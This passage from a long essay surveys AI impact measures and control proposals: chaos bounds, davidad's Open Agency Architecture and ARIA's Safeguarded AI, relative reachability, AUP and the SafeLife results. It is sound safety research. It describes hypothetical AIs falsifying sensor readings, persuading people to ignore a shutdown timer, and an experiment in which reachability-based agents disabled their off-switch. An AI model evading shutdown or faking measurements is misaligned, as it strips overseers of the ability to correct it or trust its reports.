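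Chaos also limits the agent. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, points out that a little uncertainty about the starting conditions makes some things impossible to predict reliably, however intelligent the predictor is. By Wentworth's rough estimate, each collision on a billiard table doubles the uncertainty about a ball's path. An agent that places a ball to within a nanometre loses track of it after about 26 collisions, when the uncertainty is wider than the ball. To control ten more collisions, it would have to place the ball about a thousand times more precisely, to within a small fraction of an atom's width.

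This makes it implausible that an agent could steer a hurricane with a single flap of a butterfly's wing. The protection is weaker if the agent can keep watching the balls and nudge them again. There is no protection in the keypad case, because engineers design keypads to be predictable.

Designers could instead choose variables closer to the harm. If the chosen variable is the water level in the town's streets, a flood changes the forecast for that variable and so raises $\varepsilon$, no matter which code or bribe opened the dam. This is the most practical reply, but it works only for harms that somebody thought to describe.

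Noise therefore gives us good reason to expect a small $\delta$ from a clumsy agent whose side effects are accidents, but little reason to expect one from a capable agent that gains by using something the list leaves out, as when it competes with people for resources.

### Working conditions

The bound protects people in practice only under five conditions. The table shows how the wastewater AI could break each of them.

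| Condition | What it requires | How the wastewater AI could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every harm that people care about depends on the chosen variables | Its pumps keep the town awake at night |
| Mediation | The action has no other way to affect the harm, including through timing | It releases the usual amount of solvent just as the town fills its reservoir |
| Accurate prediction | The forecasts for both worlds are close to the truth | It underestimates how much solvent a storm will wash out |
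| A long enough time window | The comparison lasts until the harm would appear | Solvent collects in the riverbed and escapes ten years later |
| Stable meaning | The variables still describe the same things when the agent acts in new ways | It switches to another poison that the solvent sensor can't detect |

Coverage is hard to achieve because the bound applies to each harm separately. If there are a hundred kinds of harm and the probability of each can rise by up to 0.011, the expected number of harms can rise by 1.1. Most of that rise could come from a 1% chance of a disaster that causes all hundred at once.

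Engineers can sometimes build mediation in by sealing the leaky valve, letting the AI control only one dial, or guarding a boundary around the people at risk, such as the town's water intake. An AI that controls only one dial can still do the wrong thing at the wrong moment, as with the floodgate. Engineers would need about 3,000 independent trials without harm to be 95% confident that the remaining chance of harm per trial is below 0.001, and the result wouldn't apply to a plan the AI had never tried.

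Forecasting errors add to $\varepsilon$. If the forecast for each world is off by up to 0.02 in total variation distance, a calculated $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 could have a true value as high as 0.05. The limits for individual actions also add up. If each action can raise the chance of harm by 0.011, the combined limit exceeds 1 after 91 actions and no longer rules anything out. An AI that acts hundreds of times a day therefore needs a limit on its total effect over the whole time window. Lengthening the window catches slower harms, but it also gives trivial disturbances more time to grow.

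Redundancy helps somewhat to keep a variable's meaning stable. An AI that tampers with the solvent sensor can keep its reading normal, but the solvent also leaves traces in the fish, the riverbed and the filters at the next town's waterworks. To hide the real concentration, the AI would have to falsify all of this evidence as well. If a customer satisfaction score exists only in one database, the AI could falsify it by changing a single number.

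## Could a short list of safety conditions rule out catastrophe?

The designers of the wastewater AI can't foresee every way it might harm the town, but they might be able to list conditions that rule out the worst harms. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, bases his plan for controlling very powerful AI on a similar hope. He wants people to specify the absence of catastrophe, plus perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, and to leave the rest of human values until later.

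Davidad compares this to protecting people's hearing, as Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023). Someone who understands nothing about music can be confident that a concert won't damage anyone's ears if the sound pressure stays below 80 decibels. The same limit works for a symphony and a pneumatic drill, because both reach the ear as changes in air pressure. It doesn't prevent ear infections, which aren't caused by sound.

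### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad stated the hope more exactly and named it the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. ("Deontic" means concerned with what an agent may or may not do.) Let a trajectory $\tau$ be a whole course of events over a limited period, including the AI's actions. A feature $f_i$ gives each trajectory a score of 0 if nothing goes wrong in some particular respect, and a negative score otherwise. The hypothesis is that some set of features, simple enough for people to understand, has this property:

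$$f_1(\tau) \approx 0,\ \dots,\ f_n(\tau) \approx 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{existential safety is very likely}$$

Existential safety means that humanity avoids extinction and comparable disasters. Part of the hypothesis is that technologies within the reach of known science could, with high probability, keep every feature at 0.

Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet. A limit of 0 decibels would protect everyone's hearing but make the concert impossible, while a limit of 150 would allow the concert but damage their hearing. davidad expects a wide range of workable conditions between such extremes. Let $Q$ be the condition that all the features are near 0. He thinks $Q$ could be much weaker than requiring everything humanity would endorse on full reflection, and still much stronger than "don't kill everyone".

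The list may not be short, since davidad expects $Q$ to combine many separate properties. Kolly and Segerie give two examples: the AI shouldn't raise anyone's chance of dying, and it shouldn't physically hurt people. davidad cites the law as a precedent. He thinks much of the historical reduction in bad things came from increasingly explicit rules about what counts as definitely bad, even though people judge individual outcomes inconsistently.

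The list also only has to work for a while. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad is optimistic about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution. But his 2022 post allows the AI's main plan to run for decades. Kolly and Segerie consider it risky to rely on a partial solution for that long, because the AI would have great influence over the world throughout that time.

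### A plan that nobody has to read

The hypothesis belongs to a larger design called the Open Agency Architecture. Its name comes from Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which argues for combining human guidance with many AI services instead of relying on one opaque agent. The architecture has four main parts.

| Part | Who produces it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| World model | AI systems drawing on existing science | People |
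| Specification | People, with help from AI systems | People |
| Plan | A powerful AI's search | Nobody needs to read it |
| Proof that the plan meets the specification | AI systems | A small, trusted program |

The world model describes how the world works at many scales, from quantum chemistry up to everyday objects, and how those scales connect. A specification can then mention a flooded street and still have an exact meaning in terms of water. Kolly and Segerie compare the model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, one set in a city and one about spaceflight. The model would include fine detail only where it matters. For example, it would include the laws of chemistry for a room where a robot is running a chemistry experiment, but not for most other rooms.

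Since scientists disagree and some things are hard to predict, the world model is a large set of models. davidad handles this uncertainty with infra-Bayesianism, a theory that uses a range of probabilities instead of one number and judges each plan by the worst case in the range. If a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 40% to 60%, a plan that needs heads is guaranteed only a 40% chance of success.

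People would write the specification in the language of the world model. AI assistants would look for trajectories that satisfy the specification but people would hate, so that people could add the conditions they had forgotten.

The plan is a neural network too complicated for anyone to follow. davidad argues that people don't need to understand it, because requirements and scientific principles are much simpler than engineering blueprints. The AI that searches for the proof doesn't need to be trustworthy either, as long as the program that checks the proof is. A bad search wastes computing time, but the checker will still reject a false proof.

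A commenter under the 2022 post illustrated this with an AI that has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The computer would have to prove that, in every model in the set, the plan has a fairly high probability of doing this and having no other effect at the level people care about. If the plan had a hidden harmful effect, it should show up in at least one model, and the proof would fail. The commenter thought most of the difficulty lay in choosing a set broad enough to expose every dangerous plan but narrow enough to let some useful plan through.

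### How the score limits the plan

A proof that an AI meets its specification does little to ensure safety if the specification favours drastic plans. davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) therefore adds several limits to the way the AI scores its plans.

The score covers the whole trajectory, not only the final state. Otherwise an AI could force everyone out of a village, lay new water pipes, bring everyone back and still receive the highest score.

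The score also stops rising once the probability of success reaches a reasonable level, such as 98%. Armstrong's early proposal capped the number of paperclips that count, but that isn't enough in an uncertain world, because an AI can always make success a little more certain by gaining power. The cap on probability works together with a penalty for diverging from the status quo, which davidad defines as the course of events in which no powerful AI acts.

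| Plan for supplying clean water | Chance of success | Divergence | Score without the cap | Score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the pipes | 98.5% | 2 | 98.498 | 97.998 |
| Also take over the power company | 99.3% | 40 | 99.26 | 97.96 |
| Take over the government | 99.9% | 900 | 99.0 | 97.1 |

The AI loses 0.001 points for each unit of divergence. Without the cap, it takes over the power company. With the cap, all three plans get 98 points for success, so the AI chooses the one with the smallest divergence penalty, which is repairing the pipes.

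A shutdown timer limits the plan further. The score doesn't count anything that happens after the timer runs out, so the AI gains nothing from power that would be useful only later. When a reader asked why the AI wouldn't talk people into ignoring the timer, davidad replied that it would have no reason to, unless training had given it some other goal. The proof is supposed to rule out such a goal.

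### Uncertainty about people

An AI can reduce the divergence penalty by taking control of things unrelated to its task and making them go as it forecast. To prevent this, davidad proposes giving the world model deep uncertainty about human behaviour, meaning uncertainty that nobody can express as probabilities. He argues that leaving people alone then becomes the best way to keep the worst-case divergence small.

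He doesn't give a formula. One way to fill it in is to compare the two courses of events within each model $m$ in the set $M$, and take the largest difference:

$$D(\text{plan}) = \max_{m \in M} \ d\big(\tau_m^{\text{plan}},\ \tau_m^{\text{status quo}}\big)$$

Suppose a town has 100 commuters, and the AI's roadworks will change the travel plans of at most 5 of them. The AI can either leave the commuters alone or force exactly 60 of them to take the train.

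| | Model forecasts exactly 60 on the train | Model allows anything from 20 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | Divergence of up to 5 | Divergence of up to 5 |
| Force 60 onto the train | Divergence of 0 | Divergence of up to 40 |

Forcing people works better than leaving them alone when the forecast is exact. Under deep uncertainty it works worse, because only 20 people might have chosen the train, while people who are left alone stay close to what they would have done.

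A commenter on the 2023 list asked how davidad would define divergence, and how an AI could accomplish anything without interfering when everything it does has butterfly effects. Another participant said they couldn't answer this directly but suggested that a plan with a short time limit is less likely to involve changing people's values.

The commuter example shows why the definition matters, because it depends on the assumption that roadworks affect at most 5 people. If the model is equally uncertain about how people react to disturbances, it may include the possibility that roadworks change the plans of 50. Leaving people alone then has a worst case of 50, so forcing them onto the train, with a worst case of 40, is again the preferred option. To avoid this, the model must have high uncertainty about what people will do but still predict with confidence that small disturbances hardly change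 it. That may be reasonable for the number of people on a train, but not for the result of a close election or the date on which two strangers meet. The designers therefore still have to choose the variables in which divergence counts.

### Harm as the crossing of a boundary

davidad hopes to write most of the safety conditions without describing what people value, by treating harm as the violation of a boundary. His starting point is the Markov blanket, the kind of boundary that Wentworth's nested shells form around an object. For a human body, it is roughly the skin, the lining of the lungs and gut, and the sense organs. A bullet can't reach the heart without passing through it.

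*«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), a post that davidad endorsed, gives two reasons for using boundaries as a minimal morality for the first very powerful AI systems. Boundaries seem to explain what is wrong with many actions that are otherwise hard to group together, and it seems possible to define them in a way a computer can use.

Kolly and Segerie report that under such conditions, an AI could protect people from violence and pandemics, because attackers and viruses come from outside a person's boundary. It probably couldn't protect them from cancer, which develops inside, because treating it would mean crossing the boundary. davidad accepts this gap because the hypothesis is only about existential safety, and cancer doesn't threaten to kill everyone. An exception for patients who consent would allow surgery, but the specification would then have to define genuine consent.

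A Markov blanket shows where the boundary is, but not which crossings are harmful, and food, medicine, light and speech all cross it. When a reader objected that the plan relied on unfinished mathematics, including the mathematics of boundaries, davidad called this basically correct. He put the chance of the plan working in time at about 30%.

In 2022 he also suggested a score for a "night watchman", an AI that guarantees everyone a baseline of security and does nothing else. In symbols, it is roughly:

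$$U = \min_i \, \min(b_i,\ r_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is 0 if nothing violates the boundary of citizen $i$ and negative otherwise, and $r_i$ is 0 if that citizen has baseline access to natural resources. Read literally, this score depends only on the worst-off citizen. If a murder counts as −100 and the watchman fails to prevent one, the score is −100 whether or not the watchman prevents a second. Adding up the violations would fix that, but it would also let the watchman kill one person to save two.

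### Persuasion

Harm through speech is the hardest to rule out. A commenter on the 2023 list imagined AI-powered propaganda that left everyone effectively insane, and argued that nobody could write a condition against it without first specifying human values or solving deep problems in philosophy. To check whether an argument is manipulative, a system would have to know whether the argument leads people to something wrong by their own values.

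davidad replied that his design avoids accidents of this kind. The superintelligent AI stays in a sealed computer and never argues with people about what is good. It may output only a smaller network that carries out the plan, with a proof that this network meets the specification. People settle all the questions of value beforehand, with help from AI systems no smarter than they are. The divergence penalty and the deep uncertainty then steer the search away from plans that use propaganda. He conceded that someone could misuse the system by giving it a detailed model of how human brains respond to language, and he relies on international controls to prevent that.

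Leaving psychology out of the model makes it hard for the AI to design effective propaganda, but it also makes ordinary communication hard to approve. If the model allows for any human reaction, its possible outcomes include one where a notice about roadworks starts a riot. Designers would have to exclude such reactions by hand or limit the AI to plans that involve hardly any contact with people.

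### What the list might miss

An AI could also cause a disaster without crossing anyone's boundary. Suppose it takes over the whole economy with everyone's agreement, waits until nobody remembers how to run a farm or a power station, and then stops working. Most people would starve, even though the AI never touched anyone.

davidad has a partial answer to this case. The night watchman's score includes access to natural resources, and his 2022 post wants $Q$ to guarantee some minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to live at least as well as before. That would forbid the AI to stop supplying food. But it is another item on the list, and someone had to think of it first.

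Some cases are hard to classify even after someone thinks of them. Another commenter described a future in which tiny robots have taken the world apart, recorded its original state and fed the data into an enormous calculation. This might be a wonderful future if the calculation contains people living good lives, but otherwise everyone is dead. Forbidding all such futures could give up a great deal of value, and permitting them could let catastrophes through. The commenter suggested forbidding them temporarily, along with any powerful AI that a panel of experts hasn't approved, and davidad confirmed that he had this in mind.

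Missing conditions also weaken one of the plan's main attractions. davidad wrote in 2022 that if any of his hypotheses proved false, people would find out before deployment, and the project would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. That is plausible if the AI can't find a proof. But if the list omits a route to disaster, a plan that takes this route may satisfy every condition and get a valid proof. People would then have to rely on the search for trajectories they would hate, which can reveal the missing condition only if the world model includes the harm and people recognise it.

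### Rules and safety

Even a complete set of good moral rules might not make an AI safe. Deontology is the family of moral theories that judge actions by rules and duties, not only by their results, and many versions forbid harming people. The philosopher William D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that AI systems following standard versions still need not be especially safe and may carry risks of their own.

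His more general point is that an AI's behavior can be moral or safe without being both. An abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few thick-skinned researchers is immoral but safe. An AI that sacrifices many human test subjects for a greater benefit is unsafe, though it may be following a respectable moral theory. When morality and safety conflict and the stakes are catastrophic, he would put safety first, partly because extinction is irreversible and nobody can be sure that an AI has the right moral principles.

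davidad's hypothesis survives this criticism better than its name suggests, because he would choose the features for their effect on survival, whether or not they amount to a correct morality. The criticism applies more directly to boundaries as a minimal morality. A rule that the AI must never violate a boundary lets it stand by during a pandemic. If it must instead minimise violations by anyone, it might confine people to their homes to stop them from hurting each other, unless confinement counts as a worse violation. The post on minimal morality reports that davidad has considered giving an AI the task of minimising violations, and its author disagrees with that version.

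Since no AI could avoid harm altogether, D'Alessandro defines a safe AI as one that doesn't harm people "unduly", and leaves it to engineers, regulators and ethicists to decide what "unduly" means. Someone would likewise have to decide what counts as "near" in davidad's "near 0".

### Proofs that are too loose to use

The proof has to cover every state that the world model allows, and there are infinitely many. A reader commenting on the 2023 list doubted that a proof could do this, even in principle. A computer would have to group the states into a manageable number of cells, and the result would depend on how well those cells matched reality.

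davidad answered that coarse cells need not make a proof wrong. One existing method gives each move between cells a range of probabilities wide enough to cover every state in the cell. The resulting limit on the risk is always valid for the world model, but it may be too loose to justify using the plan, in which case the plan never leaves the computer.

The proven limit might be much higher than the true risk. As a made-up example, suppose a controller has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster in any given hour, but with coarse cells the computer can prove only that the chance is below one in a thousand. Over 1,000 hours, the true risk is about 0.1%, while the proven limit is about 63%. Smaller cells would tighten the limit, but halving their width along each of 20 variables would multiply the number of cells by about a million.

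davidad doesn't expect existing methods to scale well. He hopes that powerful AI will find cleverer proofs, and he regards a suitable language for building the world model as the hard part. Kolly and Segerie note that researchers could verify properties of networks with about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. Checks on agents that learn by trial and error, however, still worked only in simple environments. One reviewer of their post found it implausible that anyone could prove even a robot factory safe this way, and thought that an AI would have to manage at least that much to be useful.

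No proof covers what the world model leaves out. Kolly and Segerie point out that infra-Bayesianism helps with known uncertainties when exact probabilities are hard to assign, but not with facts that nobody has considered.

### Safeguarded AI

davidad got the chance to develop the idea as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024, has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let powerful AI act in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials only with mathematical guarantees of safety.

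The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that it had cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the money to a general toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof, and dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. davidad became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme, took over as director.

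The revised programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), also gives a political reason for the change. Timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The toolkit should still be able to express a limit on the probability of harm relative to a world in which the system does nothing, the same quantity that the $\varepsilon + \delta$ bound limits. But the thesis describes the toolkit mostly by what it should eventually do.

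ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. The most concrete results ARIA describes are from a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains, which interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. In a further call for proposals, ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they verify.

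This work has good precedent. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Less has been built for the original plan. In a later review of the 2023 explanation, one of its authors was troubled that nobody had built even a toy version, such as a simple video game in which a computer proves an agent safe across a whole set of models. A reader later pointed to a new ARIA funding call that mentions a demonstration of this kind.

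A verified firewall, which davidad named as his leading candidate for a demonstration, would test whether AI can help produce large proofs, but it would hardly test the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. Engineers can already say what a firewall has to block, whereas davidad describes in his posts what the safety features must achieve without listing them.

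## Is it better to measure lost options than changed variables?

Whitelists, safety conditions and lists of variables all fail when someone leaves something off the list. Other impact measures are meant to avoid the need for a list by measuring what an agent can still achieve. Alex Turner, who had proposed the whitelisting agent under the name TurnTrout, developed one of these measures after deciding that his earlier work had started from the wrong question.

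### Small changes that cost a lot

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner argues that researchers should have asked why people find some events important instead of how different two states of the world are. He gave himself three minutes to list cases where a measure based on the identity of objects would go wrong, including losing your keys, failing a critical test, going blind, and swallowing a pill that makes murder seem fine. Each of these leaves almost every object what it was but makes the person much less able to get what they wanted.

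According to Turner, an event has an impact on people to the extent that it changes how well they could achieve their goals. Turner accepts that something physical has to differ before an event can matter. When keys fall down a drain, their location changes, and a long enough list of variables would include that change. But moving the keys to another pocket also changes their location, without affecting what the owner can do. To tell the two cases apart, the list would also need to include which doors are locked and who has a spare key.

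A commenter on the post gave the opposite case. Moving a stack of money from the Moon to Alpha Centauri is an enormous physical change, but it hardly matters because nobody could spend the money in either place.

### What a list can still protect

Variables have two advantages that Turner's cases don't affect. People can read a list of them and notice what is missing. An inspector can also measure the solvent in a river later, while no instrument can measure what a robot would have achieved if it had tried to do something else.

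A list of variables can also protect things that nobody's options depend on. Suppose a robot causes a dog an hour of pain but no lasting injury. Afterwards, everyone can still do whatever they could before, so a measure of lost options gives the pain almost no weight unless one of the goals it considers is the dog's comfort. The same goes for the loss of a species of deep-sea fish that no one would ever have caught, studied or seen. A variable for pain or the number of fish would count the harm in full.

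### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure options by how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan, $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the plan takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set $S$ of all states:

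$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

The actual state is $s_t$ and the baseline is $s'_t$. The maximum with 0 means that only losses count.

In an invented example, a vase can be on a table, on a shelf or in pieces, and a robot can move it or break it in one step. In the baseline, the vase is on the table.

| Reachability of | From the baseline | After moving the vase to the shelf | After breaking it |
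|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the table | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Vase on the shelf | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase in pieces | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average loss | – | 0.03 | 0.63 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is 19 times the penalty for moving it, although nobody told the robot that vases are valuable. If $\gamma$ is 1, so that delays don't matter, there is no penalty for moving the vase. A cooking robot can still break eggs for an omelette if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

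An older and simpler measure checks only whether the agent could get back to the baseline. It gives any irreversible act the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure and relative reachability on a board where a robot had to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down trapped it in a corner. Pushing it to the right was better but still not exactly reversible, because the robot could push the box back but would end up on the other side of the box. The older measure gave both pushes the full penalty, so the robot took the shorter route and trapped the box. With relative reachability, the robot pushed the box to the right, because trapping it in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

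### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) defines impact in terms of goals instead of states. Its measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine becomes less able to achieve most goals that anyone might give it there, including the correct goal that its designers failed to write down. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals may therefore stay able to pursue the correct one.

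The agent's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the best total score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the scores.

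Suppose a robot has to get past a crate and has three auxiliary goals. The numbers, again invented, are the best scores it can get on each goal.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push the crate right | Push the crate into a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate in its original place | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Crate by the door | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Robot at the window | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Pushing the crate right changes the scores by 0.4 in total, and pushing it into the corner changes them by 1.9. Dividing by 2.4, the sum of the scores for doing nothing, gives penalties of 0.17 and 0.79. Suppose the task reward is 1 for the corner route and 0.95 for pushing right, which is slower, and $\lambda$ is 0.67. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the penalty from each reward leaves 0.47 for the corner route and 0.84 for the slower one, so the robot pushes the crate right.

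The experiments used much less sensible goals than these. Turner and colleagues generated 30 for each trial by giving every state of a small board a random number between 0 and 1. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner in one test and bumped into a person in another, while the AUP agent finished both tasks without doing either. In the crate test, five random goals were enough. If the agent's prospects on different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "avoid side effects". They take the result as evidence that these prospects tend to rise and fall together.

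AUP penalises gains in options as well as losses, even though people don't usually mind a robot becoming more able to do what they want. It counts gains because a robot that expects someone to shut it down gains options by disabling its off-switch and loses none, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In a test, agents using relative reachability or a version of AUP that counted only losses disabled the switch, and an agent using full AUP did not.

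Even full AUP had to look several steps ahead. A robot that can disable the switch now or one step later gains very little by doing it now, so comparing that action with a single step of doing nothing gives a penalty of only 1, before scaling. Comparing it with doing nothing until the shutdown happens gives a penalty of 250. Penalising gains can also stop an agent from making changes that people would welcome, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

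### SafeLife

These boards had a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provides a harder test, with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. An agent moves around the grid creating and destroying cells, and it can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it. Wainwright and Eckersley thought both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments like this.

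*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in the SafeLife gridworld. Agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but not for leaving nearby green patterns alone. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

With billions of possible states, an agent could never learn how well it can achieve goals that assign a random number to each one. The researchers instead had the agent take random actions for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do this, then 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty. For comparison, the researchers trained one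 agent with no penalty and another with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | AUP's reward compared with the ordinary agent's | Agent with a penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
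| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The researchers had not expected a single goal to work so well. They suspect that destroying patterns lowers the agent's prospects on most goals at once, so any one of them can reveal the damage. But this doesn't explain why four or eight goals did worse than one, when more goals had helped on the small boards. They also tried replacing the trained network with a fixed random formula. It cut side effects by almost half on the task with yellow cells but only slightly on the others, so the trained network probably contributed something.

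The comparison with changed cells was an unfair test of measuring changed variables in general. The agent penalised for changed cells was judged against the starting state, so every yellow cell that appeared by chance counted against it, which probably explains much of its failure on the last task. On the two tasks where AUP did worst, this agent caused fewer side effects than AUP. The researchers also tested the agents on their training boards. The side-effect score is itself based on a chosen variable, the arrangement of the green cells. Designers who knew that green cells mattered could have penalised changes to them directly, so AUP's advantage is for designers who don't know which variables matter.

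### Twenty vases

A measure of options still needs a set of states or goals, and choosing that set can matter as much as choosing variables. In an example that isn't from these papers, a room contains 20 vases that nobody can mend. States differ only in which vases are broken, so there are $2^{20}$ of them, about a million. The robot can break any vase at any time, and delays don't matter. The table shows the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$.

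| Vases the robot breaks | Relative reachability | AUP, random goals | AUP, one goal for each vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 1 |

With twenty vases, breaking one puts half of all states out of reach, because that vase is intact in half of them. Relative reachability therefore gives the first broken vase half of the maximum penalty. Once ten are broken, breaking the other ten adds only about 0.001 of the maximum. The penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but it gives a robot that has already broken ten almost no reason to be careful with the rest.

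Random goals have the opposite fault, because the penalty becomes large only when almost no states are left. Each goal gives every state a random score, and the robot can reach whichever remaining state scores highest. Breaking the first vase leaves half a million of the original million states, but the best of those scores nearly as high as the best of the million, so the loss is about one millionth. Raising $\lambda$ wouldn't help much in practice, because once delays count, a step across the room changes the robot's prospects by far more than a millionth.

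The last column shows the behavior most people would want, but it depends on having one goal for each vase, "keep this vase intact". Somebody has to know that the vases exist and matter to write those goals, and with them AUP is a penalty on 20 chosen variables.

The suggested improvements to both measures involve being more selective about what to measure. Calculating relative reachability exactly means comparing every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small boards, so Krakovna and colleagues propose using a set of representative states. They also suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, and learning those weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues imagine training a robot first to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using these as the auxiliary goals for a more ambitious job. I think this is the most attractive version of AUP, because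 people could understand the goals, and each goal would cover anything that affects it, so nobody would need to list every object. Someone would still have to choose the goals.

In SafeLife, the neural network determined the variable, a single number, and nobody could easily tell what it stood for. Turner himself accepts that the agent's description of the world must be detailed enough to represent what people care about. Otherwise AUP, like whitelisting, misses the loss of data when a hard drive is wiped.

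### Whose options?

Turner's account of impact concerns what people can achieve, but AUP measures what the agent can achieve. Suppose a robot takes down a wheelchair ramp to shorten its route and could put the ramp back within a minute. The robot can still achieve every goal involving the ramp almost as well as before, so the penalty is tiny. But a wheelchair user who arrives after the robot has left can't get into the building. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli acknowledge that the agent may also have distant effects that never change what it can achieve itself.

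Measuring people's options directly would fix this but bring back the problem of describing human values. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of what people want and of the concepts they use, whereas changes in the state of the world seem easier to calculate. Without that understanding, the commenter argued, the AI would either do nothing or make many mistakes. Another reader replied that the understanding might not have to be very good, because slightly wrong auxiliary goals only make the AI's penalty slightly wrong, while an AI that pursues a slightly wrong main goal with all its power could cause a catastrophe.

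It is also unclear whether the AI should preserve what people can achieve or what they believe they can achieve. People may want things that exist only in their beliefs, such as happiness for ghosts, and it is hard to see what preserving their real chances of getting those things would mean. Preserving what people believe they can achieve is worse, because the AI could do it by keeping them from learning the truth. In Turner's example, a driver heading for a cliff is about to notice it, which would lower the driver's estimate of what they can still achieve. An AI that protected this estimate would distract the driver. Turner agreed that the formal definitions weren't good enough to serve as an AI's explicit objective. AUP has the more modest aim of stopping an AI from taking away people's power to get what they want.

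### Many goals, few variables

Wentworth suggested on AXRP that the two families of measures may be measuring much the same thing. In a large world, most things are far from any given place, so most goals mainly concern distant things. An agent with such a goal will care about the information that persists over that distance, which in his theory is what makes up abstractions. Averaging over a wide range of goals would then pick out the same high-level variables that people use.

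The commenter who gave the example of money on the Moon described people doing something similar. They group together all the places from which they could walk over and pick the money up, and call this having it within reach. If concepts form this way, the variables people find natural already summarise their options.

Wentworth's remark is a sketch, though, and the example of the twenty vases shows that the result depends heavily on which goals are averaged. If the goals give random scores to every exact arrangement of vases, losing one vase barely affects the average, but the loss still shows up if the goals are about individual vases. His argument works only if most goals are of the second kind, about things that people would recognise at a distance.

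He told AXRP that AUP would "more or less work" for stopping an AI from wrecking the rest of the world, but that an AI limited this way couldn't do much of interest. In his example, people ask for an exotic material that takes a huge amount of energy to make. A low-impact AI would make as little of it as possible. Raising the permitted impact until the AI makes enough doesn't solve the problem, because people want the material to change the world with it.

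### Later versions

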